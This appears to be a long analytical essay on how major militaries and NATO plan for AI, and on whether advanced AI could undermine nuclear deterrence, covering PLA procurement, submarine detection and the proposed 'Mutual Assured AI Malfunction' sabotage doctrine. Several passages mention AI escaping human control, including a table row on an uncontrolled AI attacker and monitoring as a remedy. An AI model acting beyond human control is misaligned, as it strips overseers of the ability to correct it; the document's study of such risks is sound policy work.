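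AGI is not a planning subject in this literature. Wang and colleagues found little about AI that escapes human control, about escalation, or about AI helping others to acquire weapons of mass destruction. They suggest that PLA researchers may not take these dangers seriously, may discuss them only in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese colonel, read about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's newspaper published in 2023, and found that the writers did acknowledge loss of human control and unintended escalation. The two studies covered different years and largely different publications. Engineers writing about sonar have less reason to discuss escalation than theorists do, so the scarcity of such discussion in technical journals may be weak evidence of what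 senior officers think.

### AI and China's nuclear decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) noted that the white paper reaffirmed China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first but gave little explanation for the growth of China's arsenal. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, a new chapter places AI beside outer space and cyberspace as a field in which China wants to help write the rules.

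The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the software used to determine whether an attack is under way. That gap is becoming more important. The Pentagon sees China's nuclear posture shifting towards what it calls an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch its missiles after detecting incoming ones but before they landed. The Washington Times (2025) reported this shift as a growing danger to the United States. Leaders would have minutes to decide. If a program had classified the radar tracks, a person would still give the order, but nobody would have had time to check the classification.

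China's support for international rules on military AI also has limits. In February 2026 China, like the United States, declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on the subject. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student paper commissioned by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

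### What the Chinese army has tried to buy

Procurement records differ from doctrine as evidence because an army that wants a working product has to describe it accurately to the firms that might build it, whereas a newspaper article may be meant to inspire the troops or alarm a rival. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study, uses more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

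The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and referred back to the Chinese originals. For this first report, they focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work.

Many of the requests addressed American strengths. The PLA asked for software to find submarines in sonar data, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and calculate the orbits of satellites. It also wanted a single system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests concerned what people believe. One was for a deepfake system with a searchable library of faces, voices and text in at least ten languages, and another was for tools to detect deepfakes.

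The PLA also wants software that analyses news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension and help commanders respond. Probasco and colleagues expect this to complicate deterrence. If Washington moved a carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis while American politicians made angry speeches, a Chinese diplomat might see the carrier as the real message, but a program trained on public text might give more weight to the speeches. Governments would need to consider how the other side's software might interpret their signals.

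The figure of 9,000 overstates the effort. The study counts a document as AI-related if it may involve AI, AI hardware or data collection, so cameras for a military base can qualify. Some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The requests include no major weapons systems. Most have small budgets, and many have deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes. The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because too many were vague or served several purposes, so the study cannot show which fields get most of the money.

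The records also do not show what suppliers delivered or whether it worked. The documents are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual requests because of their sensitivity, so its findings are hard to check independently. The study is strong evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely, but weak evidence of what the PLA can do. It makes the same distinction itself, and calls for continued monitoring of open sources to detect changes in priorities and early signs that units are using the systems.

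### The Pentagon's report on China's military

The Pentagon sends Congress a report on China's armed forces every year, and it released the 25th edition on 23 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025). In *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese navy, lists the report's main revelations, none of which concerns AI. They include plans for nine aircraft carriers by 2035, a missile that could hit ships far across the Pacific and the removal of many senior officers.

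In passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities made progress on large language models in 2024 and narrowed the gap with the leading American models. The officials named three military uses: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers, and tailoring false content to particular audiences. They also described "military-civil fusion", the policy through which the PLA draws on civilian companies and laboratories, as a way to bring commercial advances into military systems.

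The Pentagon regards Chinese AI chiefly as an enabler of other forces. The summary quoted by The Washington Times lists nuclear, maritime, long-range conventional, cyber and space forces as the capabilities that can directly threaten Americans, and it omits AI. The omission makes sense if AI does harm only through those forces, but less sense if AI changes how dangerous each of them is, because a reader who assessed them one by one would miss the common cause. The report's passages on language models also describe developments from 2024, though it came out at the end of 2025. That delay matters little for aircraft carriers, but a language model can be out of date within months.

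### Russia: ambitious statements and a thin record

In 2017 Russia's President Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2021 Russian officials made AI a priority for the next state armaments programme, and in 2022 the defence ministry set up an AI department and adopted a concept for the use of AI in the armed forces. Russian diplomats have cited the concept in United Nations debates, where they argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons.

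Russia's formal doctrine contains much less about AI. The 2014 military doctrine includes drones and robotic weapons among the features of modern war. The nuclear deterrence policy that Putin approved in November 2024 lists missile defences, hypersonic weapons and strike drones, but not AI, among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces are meant to deter. The policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Russia has made no public commitment on AI comparable to the one Xi made with Biden.

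The war in Ukraine provides better evidence of how Russian forces use AI and related software. According to Grantland and colleagues, they have preferred small programs for particular tasks to a single network that connects everything. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates ranges and firing data, and ZOV Maps shows units where they are. By 2025 Russian forces were also collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve their tactics. Russian officials have admitted to being one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. This deserves some weight because officials seldom exaggerate their own weakness in wartime, though they may do so to seek funding.

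In these uses, AI supports drones and artillery. Russia's national AI strategy, first issued in 2019, names "strong" AI, a term close to AGI, as a long-term research aim, but it is a civilian document, and no published military plan takes up the idea. It is unclear who in Moscow assesses foreign AI. Russia's clearest defensive need, which Ukraine shares, is to keep drones working under jamming.

### Britain and France

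Three outside reviewers, led by former NATO secretary general George Robertson, wrote Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations. The reviewers called for an immediate shift towards autonomy and AI in the conventional forces. The government promised more than £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web", due in 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons so that one service can strike targets another has found. The web resembles the kill chains that PLA researchers write about.

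Britain's Strategic Defence Review treats the nuclear deterrent as a separate enterprise with its own chapter, and AI as a technology for use across all the forces. Britain is also setting up a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to defend against attacks on networks. Funding is the weak point, because the review's follow-up, a Defence Investment Plan that was to show what the forces would buy and give up, missed its deadline of autumn 2025. But a new body, UK Defence Innovation, received a protected budget of £400 million a year for new technology, including AI.

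AGI is not among the review's main commitments. The British organisation that comes closest to studying it is the AI Security Institute, a civilian body within the science ministry. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including some that could contribute to a loss of control, and works with the defence ministry's laboratory. It probably knows more about the newest models than most military staffs do, but it does not write the scenarios the forces use to decide what to buy. The public record does not show how far its findings reach the officials who write those scenarios.

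France has concentrated its military AI work in an agency, AMIAD, founded in 2024. Grantland and colleagues report that France plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. They also report a supercomputer for the agency and agreements with Mistral, the leading French developer of language models. The agency's projects include AI for jamming systems, and the first planned uses of Mistral's models include maritime surveillance. In a 2019 report, the French defence ministry warned that forces without AI would miss a technological turning point and lose their operational advantage.

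The French stress independence from foreign suppliers more than the British do. The US government's dispute over suppliers was mainly with a domestic company, whereas France's supplier might be in another country and subject to that country's laws. Independence may leave France with weaker models if French companies fall behind American ones. Grantland and colleagues also warn that officers could rely too heavily on AI advice where France has not clearly specified standards for testing and oversight.

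In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the statement by Xi and Biden, because informing a decision includes warning and analysis. How much the promise rules out depends on the meaning of "critical", which the three governments did not define.

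### NATO

NATO owns few forces. It agrees on common plans and asks each member to provide a share of the troops and equipment, so its strategies affect what members buy more than what the alliance does. NATO's list of emerging and disruptive technologies has nine entries: AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, biotechnology, space, hypersonic systems, new materials, energy and propulsion, and communications networks. AI and autonomous systems are listed separately, although most autonomous systems now depend on AI. Nuclear weapons are not on the list because the allies cover them in their main strategy, as the supreme guarantee of their security.

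NATO members adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024 to take account of generative AI. Under the strategy, members are to adopt AI faster and protect themselves against its use by others. They also agreed on six principles for responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised strategy calls for a shared network of testing facilities and attention to AI-generated disinformation. The published summary contains no plan for AGI.

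NATO's scientific organisation publishes a 20-year technology forecast for the alliance. The 2025 edition lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology among its main trends. That year NATO also bought a version of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. The purchase gave commanders a working system quickly but made them dependent on an American supplier, a dependence France is trying to avoid.

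### What the published plans have in common, and what they leave out

| | Main view of AI | Who assesses it | Plan for AGI in published military documents | Defensive or monitoring need named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Enabler of faster kill chains, and a chance to overtake the United States | Military academies publish research; intelligence judgements are secret | None found | Protection against deception, backdoors and attacks on computing centres |
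| Russia | Enabler for drones and artillery, despite larger claims by leaders | Unclear | None found; a civilian strategy names "strong" AI as a research aim | Drones that resist jamming |
| Britain | Enabler across the conventional forces | Military intelligence and laboratories, and the civilian AI Security Institute | Not among the main commitments of the 2025 review | Defence of networks |
| France | Enabler, and a test of national independence | AMIAD and the defence ministry | None found | Freedom from foreign suppliers |
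| NATO | One of nine emerging technologies | Its science organisation | None in the published AI strategy | Shared testing, and defence against hostile use and disinformation |

Differences in the table reflect what governments publish as well as what they plan. China appears to have the widest range of projects partly because its army advertised for suppliers and researchers collected the advertisements. Russia may have projects for which there is no comparable record. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were still "shrouded in secrecy". Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

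Subjects missing from published plans are especially hard to interpret. A general staff that had never thought about AGI and one that studied it only in secret would both publish nothing about it. The American steering committee on advanced AI is publicly known because Congress created it by law and ordered a report. China and Russia have no legislature that would force them to disclose a similar body, so the absence of AGI from their published plans is weaker evidence of neglect than its absence from American plans would be.

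## The view that advanced AI could undo deterrence

The governments described so far mostly expect AI to make their existing forces work better. But some researchers, including a few at an American nuclear weapons laboratory and at the AI company OpenAI, worry that a country with much better AI than its rivals might learn to find and destroy their nuclear weapons, or to stop them in flight. It could then attack without fearing the retaliation that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

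Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Countries protect it mainly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. The hidden weapons limit what even a much richer enemy can demand. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview, gives the example of the United States, which is 15 times as wealthy as Russia but cannot dictate to it. In the interview, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the two researchers said that much of what is at stake in the AI competition depends on whether this limit survives. Even a large lead in AI will bring only limited power if it does, but without it the leader could threaten and coerce everyone else. They think the limit will probably survive. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger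 Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large enough lead could end it.

### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI greatly speeds up science and engineering.
2. Faster science produces ways to find submarines, blind sensors or stop missiles.
3. Countries take decades to build their nuclear forces and many years to change them, so they cannot respond in time.
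4. A lead in AI could therefore become a decisive military lead.

The most direct statement of this view comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the present course will fail. It says the forces now on order cannot by themselves keep the United States safe, because officials planned them when almost nobody expected broadly capable AI. Jason Pruet also worked on *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI and published three months later. That paper makes no forecast, but lists the technical questions that someone would have to answer before making one. It draws on interviews with senior officials and researchers, none of whom felt able to predict what AI will do to international security.

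Both organisations have a vested interest. Generous and colleagues ask for an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories, where they work, and OpenAI sells the kind of model such a factory would run. This is a reason to check each premise separately, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Other institutes have taken the possibility seriously without predicting it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as the first of the five problems. The others are shifts in national power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries race. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, describes a wonder weapon as something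 that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

Generous and colleagues distinguish four ways in which deterrence could fail.

| Failure | How AI could cause it | What the Los Alamos paper proposes |
|---|---|---|
| The victim cannot strike back | A breakthrough defeats its nuclear forces | Many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed |
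| The victim does not know whom to strike | Cyber attacks and slow-acting biological weapons are hard to trace, and disinformation can hide the attacker | No specific remedy |
| A crisis turns into a war by an unfamiliar route | Nobody knows which uses of AI, or attacks on it, a rival would treat as acts of war | Agreed rules on attacking AI infrastructure, and measures to build confidence |
| The attacker is an AI that people do not control | It may not fear punishment | Monitoring, more secrecy about how defenders detect it, and response teams ready in advance |

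Today, satellites detect missile launches and laboratories can trace nuclear material, so a nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay anonymous. A biological weapon that nobody could trace would weaken deterrence even if every submarine stayed hidden. The paper acknowledges that its remedy for the first failure also carries a risk. Rivals who saw the United States preparing many new ways to strike would probably prepare their own, which could lead to a destabilising arms race.

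### Whether AI speeds up military science

Generous and colleagues show how badly a forecast can fail by imagining an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who extends the trends of the time. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers raised their accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, they would not have reached until the 2070s the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Another AI system, FourCastNet, ran weather simulations 45,000 times as fast as older methods. Computers that double in speed every 18 months would have taken until about 2045 to match that gain. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable materials a year before a third AI project predicted nearly 400,000.

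These cases show that AI can break a trend, but the paper picked them because they succeeded. Protein-folding researchers already had a large archive of measured structures to train AI on. A material that a computer predicts to be stable still has to be made and tested, and most will turn out to have no military use. The cases are better evidence that forecasts of scientific progress are unreliable than that all of science is about to accelerate.

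The paper's argument about cost applies more widely, for example to finding a new way to factor large numbers, which would break some kinds of encryption. Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month and working very efficiently, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each attempt had only a tiny chance of success, it would cost little to keep trying.

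This works when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Anyone can check a factored number by multiplying the factors. The paper puts new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which is more doubtful. A program can test a new method on old sonar recordings, but the recordings contain few examples of the quietest submarines, and a navy would want trials at sea before it relied on the method for the country's survival. Similarly, AI might propose a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but engineers would still need years of flight tests to find out whether it hits its targets.

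Pruet and colleagues report that specialists disagree widely on how much AI will speed up science. They contrast Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 with a warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science down if accurate predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but that few people have measured it. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add, correctly, that a government would keep such a breakthrough secret, but this is not evidence that one exists.

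### How hard it would be to find the submarines

The second premise matters most for submarines, because the United States, Britain, France and Russia all count on theirs to survive a first strike. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a sensitive enough instrument can detect a submarine by measuring the distortion. Instruments made with superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are very sensitive but need extreme cold. Navies could more easily deploy superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues note that AI is beginning to help in the search for these materials; so far, nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

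At a distance, the magnetic signal of a submarine's hull falls with the cube of the range, so a sensor ten times as sensitive detects the same submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. If the old sensor covers a circle one kilometre in radius, a navy would need about 320,000 of them to cover a million square kilometres, or about 69,000 of the new ones. The North Atlantic covers some 40 million square kilometres. Beyond a certain point, greater sensitivity stops helping because waves and natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field drown out the signal. AI cannot strengthen the signal, but it can help separate it from this noise, and it might make sensors cheap enough to scatter in huge numbers.

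An attacker also has to find all the submarines at about the same time. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, its chance of locating all eight is 43 per cent. It would need about a 99 per cent chance of locating each one to have a better than 90 per cent chance of finding them all. Each new American submarine will carry 16 missiles with several warheads apiece, so missing one would be a catastrophe for the attacker. This calculation treats the eight searches as independent, which favours the defender. A method that exposed one submarine might expose the whole class, because all the boats share a design.

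AI might also find submarines without a better sensor. The interview summary mentions software that fuses very large sets of sensor data, combining many weak clues. A navy's habits can also reveal where its submarines are. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, saw both an opportunity and a risk in enemies finding American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". A program that analysed years of port visits, supply orders and crew movements could narrow down where a submarine is likely to be. This seems a more immediate danger than a transparent ocean, and a navy can do more about it by varying its routes and timetables.

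Submarine crews can also demagnetise their hulls and stay farther from places where an enemy has laid sensors, and crews of mobile missile launchers can use tunnels and decoys. Decoys are an old problem for missile defence, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in the vacuum of space and the defender has to tell them apart within minutes. AI would help the defender do this, but it would also help the attacker design better balloons.

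*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more generally that a clever plan in war can still be a gamble. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. If the French had recognised the plan sooner, they could have sent troops there and encircled the German army. An AGI might have chosen the same plan, but the attack could still have failed. The essay considers cyber operations the most plausible field in which AGI could greatly outperform people.

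An attacker who used a cyber attack to cut submarines off from their government would not need to find them. Britain prepares for a similar emergency by having each prime minister write letters for the submarine commanders to open if the government at home no longer exists. A cyber attack cannot alter paper in a safe, which suggests that some protection against a very advanced attack could be simple. The letters also leave the decision whether to retaliate to instructions written before the crisis.

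### Submarines and budget cycles

The third premise concerns time. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. If the submarines retire around 2080, as the paper's figures imply, they would face detection methods otherwise expected 50 years after their retirement, before the last of the twelve boats had even gone on its first patrol. The example shows what a tenfold acceleration would mean, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

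METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides some evidence about the pace of AI itself. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, used a stricter success rate of 80 per cent and estimated a doubling time of a little over four months.

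If the length of task a model can do doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* months. A Pentagon office waits roughly two years between first asking for money and spending it. The table starts from a model that succeeds at a 16-hour task half the time, and a year in the table is 2,000 working hours.

| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
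|---|---|---|
| Two years (a budget cycle) | 64-fold, or about six months of human work | 11-fold, or about one month |
| Five years (about when the first Columbia submarine should be ready) | 33,000-fold, or about 260 years | 380-fold, or about three years |

At either rate, an official who asks for money to defend against today's AI will spend it when AI is much stronger. The two-year row supports the worry about planning. The five-year row shows why the trend should not be extended much further. After five years the forecasts differ by a factor of 86, even though the two rates could easily seem close. It is also unclear what a 260-year task would be, since nobody could time a person doing one. The formula gives meaningless numbers for the submarine's whole service life.

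METR warns against reading too much into the figures. It considers measurements above 16 hours, where the table starts, unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. In March 2026 it corrected its method and lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Success half the time is also a low standard for military work, and the tasks a model can do with 80 per cent success are much shorter. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work and can usually be scored automatically. Writing software for a week without help is little evidence that a model could plan sea trials, and no one knows how much an increase in task length would speed up physics research.

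The delay also affects the attacker. A country that discovers how to detect submarines still has to manufacture the sensors, place them across an ocean that rivals patrol, and build enough weapons to strike every contact at once. This would probably take years, and the work would be hard to hide. Meanwhile, the submarine's owner can change its tactics, software and coatings without replacing it, and older boats have received many such changes. Slow construction is therefore much less of a handicap than the dates of the Columbia programme make it seem, unless the attack needs little new hardware. The third premise is strongest for attacks of that kind, which include cyber operations and better analysis of existing sensor data.

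*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, responds that nuclear weapons only give a threatened country time to make its forces harder to destroy. Without comparable AI, the post argues, that country would make these improvements too slowly, and the country leading in AI would eventually overtake it. This is plausible if the lead is large and lasts for many years, but less so if the follower is a few months behind, because its own AI could then propose most of the same countermeasures soon afterwards.

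### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as an autonomous system at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field. Those who want their country to race for it usually assume that the winner gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. If so, the competition would resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such domination. They also argue that believing it would is itself dangerous, because a government that expects to lose everything has a reason to start a war first.

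CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, mainly considers what would happen if China reached AGI first. According to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an account of the report in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes holds that being first to AGI, meaning human-level performance across a wide range of tasks, would not automatically bring supremacy. The winner would have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military strength. He also finds that China does not now pursue AGI as a formal national goal, though its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. This weakens the assumption that a race for AGI is already under way.

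Whether advanced AI could undo deterrence depends largely on whether AI improves smoothly. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In one, more computing brings steadily better AI, and a country that is behind can tolerate the gap. In the other, capabilities arrive in jumps, and a small lead suddenly matters a great deal. In their example from military planning, a commander sets a trap that looks attractive for five moves and turns out badly on the sixth. A planning system that looks six moves ahead will avoid the trap but one that looks only five ahead will not, so a small improvement in foresight completely changes the result. They also describe a middle case, in which AI is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, and cite recent progress in cyber security as an example.

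A calculation shows why these cases lead to different behaviour. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's lead will become decisive, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that an attack on the rival's AI project would prevent this, and *C* the attacker's own loss from attacking, including from retaliation. The country that is behind has a reason to attack if *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100, *C* is 30 and *s* is 50 per cent. If AI improves smoothly and *p* is 10 per cent, attacking prevents an expected loss of 5, which is less than 30, so waiting is better. If AI improves in jumps and *p* is 90 per cent, attacking prevents an expected loss of 45, so the country has a reason to attack. Whether a given lead is harmless or causes a war can therefore depend on what the weaker side believes about *p*.

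If governments believe that AI undermines deterrence, that belief could itself weaken deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear field. A country that lost this confidence, rightly or wrongly, might prepare to launch at the first warning.

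### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to turn this fear into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Delaney summarises their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Great powers will fear for their survival if one of them alone builds superintelligence, which here means AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. Rivals will therefore stop the project with cyber attacks on its data centres or, if necessary, strikes on the computers and power supplies. A government that expects this would not try to build superintelligence.

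The sabotage could start with secretly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes. The three authors think sabotage would be fairly easy and that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. To keep MAIM stable, they want governments to announce in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build AI data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

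MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is an unmistakable event, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before any attack, in response to a project. No agreed line separates an ordinary AI project from a bid for dominance. The same data centre can train a customer service chatbot one month and a model for weapons research the next, and a model's capabilities may not be apparent until training is over. Generous and colleagues observe that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and that a gap of a few months could tempt one side to strike the other's infrastructure. A government may also cross a rival's line without knowing it, or assume that a rival that ignored one crossing will ignore the next. MAIM also depends heavily on whether governments can detect each other's projects.

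A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is also hard to believe. If bombing them risked nuclear war, the cost *C* in the calculation above would be about as large as the loss *L*, and attacking would never be worthwhile. As long as nuclear deterrence works, it protects data centres along with everything else. Secret sabotage is a more credible threat because *C* is lower, but it is less likely to stop a project for good, and revealing the method in advance helps the victim block it. MAIM works best if there is a form of sabotage that is effective, mild enough not to start a war and known to the other side, but it is uncertain whether any exists.

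In his report for CNAS, Stokes examines such attacks as the last in a series of increasingly risky options that includes diplomacy, faster American development, and copying or stealing the Chinese technology. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his judgement that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would carry the greatest risk of escalation. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that he also doubts bombing would work, because an AGI might run in many places and its owners could copy or move it. A finished model that fits on a few portable drives would be hard to destroy with a missile. This objection is weaker earlier, when a project still depends on one very large group of computers for training, so a government that wanted to strike would have to do so before it could be sure what it was striking.

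The reaction to the report shows how such threats can go wrong. The South China Morning Post put military strikes in its headline, and Stokes had to explain on X that analysing an option is not the same as recommending it. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the report as a sign of thinking close to the US government and called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", though it may have exaggerated its alarm for effect. Stokes had written one chapter of options at a private institute, with explicit warnings, whereas a government that adopted MAIM would have to make the threat officially and be prepared to carry it out. He made the more modest recommendation that Washington follow the computing, the talent and the performance of the leading models more closely, and rehearse these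 crises.

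## The view that AI will change military power slowly

Some scholars of technology doubt that armed forces can quickly turn better AI models into military power. People who fear that a lead in AI could undo deterrence assume they can. The scholars expect AI to change war a great deal eventually, but they think armies will need years or decades to reorganise around it. They also think planners who overrate AI will waste money and rely on machines too early.

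### The example of electricity

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and brings its full benefits only after people change the machines and habits around it. Steam power, electricity and computers are examples. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies how armed forces adopted electricity up to the end of the First World War, as a guide to what AI might do.

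Armed forces were slow to adopt electricity, and they used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns rather than for the electric weapons that writers of the time expected. In 1911, for example, an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up an enemy's ammunition without warning. The dynamo dates from 1866, but even the quickest forces did not use the main electrical inventions widely until shortly before 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

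Most people who understood electricity worked outside the military. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Russia was worse off because it had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt its messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men. Russia's submarines were much closer to British standards because they needed only a few specialists, whom the navy could train without a strong industry.

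Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had its breakthroughs in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, armed forces may not feel its full effect until around the 2050s. They expect most of that effect to come through communications, intelligence, logistics and more productive factories, and less from autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that a single historical case is limited evidence. Electricity also needed power stations and cables, whereas AI can run on computers and networks that armed forces have spent decades installing.

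Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that innovations spread slowly when they are expensive or require armed forces to reorganise. He later suggested that AI could spread quickly, and narrow the gaps between strong and weak forces, if military algorithms resemble commercial ones. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying a generator does not electrify an army. How quickly AI spreads depends largely on how much reorganisation a ready-made product still requires. An army can adopt a chatbot with little reorganisation, but it would need far more to use a network that links sensors to missile crews.

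### Why good models fail in the field

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that useful AI products will take decades to spread through society, even if AI methods improve fast. They cite an August 2024 study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

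This argument does not require AI progress to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) corrects readers who adopted its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model would not refute that view.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because much of it is secret and armed forces compete under different conditions. Anyone who applies their conclusions to defence has to show that the causes of delay also operate there. One cause, the difficulty of knowing from tests how a model will behave in use, clearly does. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis,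 so during testing the program had been relying on doctors' own diagnoses to detect the condition.

An army could easily make the same mistake. Engineers might train a model to recognise missile launchers in photographs that analysts took after finding the launchers, so the pictures would be sharp and centred on the target. The model would do well on similar pictures but badly when it had to search a forest. An enemy would reduce its accuracy further by changing the camouflage after the first strikes.

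The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) applies this caution to the Pentagon. It criticises companies that market language models as immediate replacements for intelligence analysts, although the models still invent facts and need large, clean and secure data sets that the Pentagon often lacks. Its best example is air defence. Planners have proposed networks larger than Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system, but there is probably too little data to let one run on its own with a high degree of trust.

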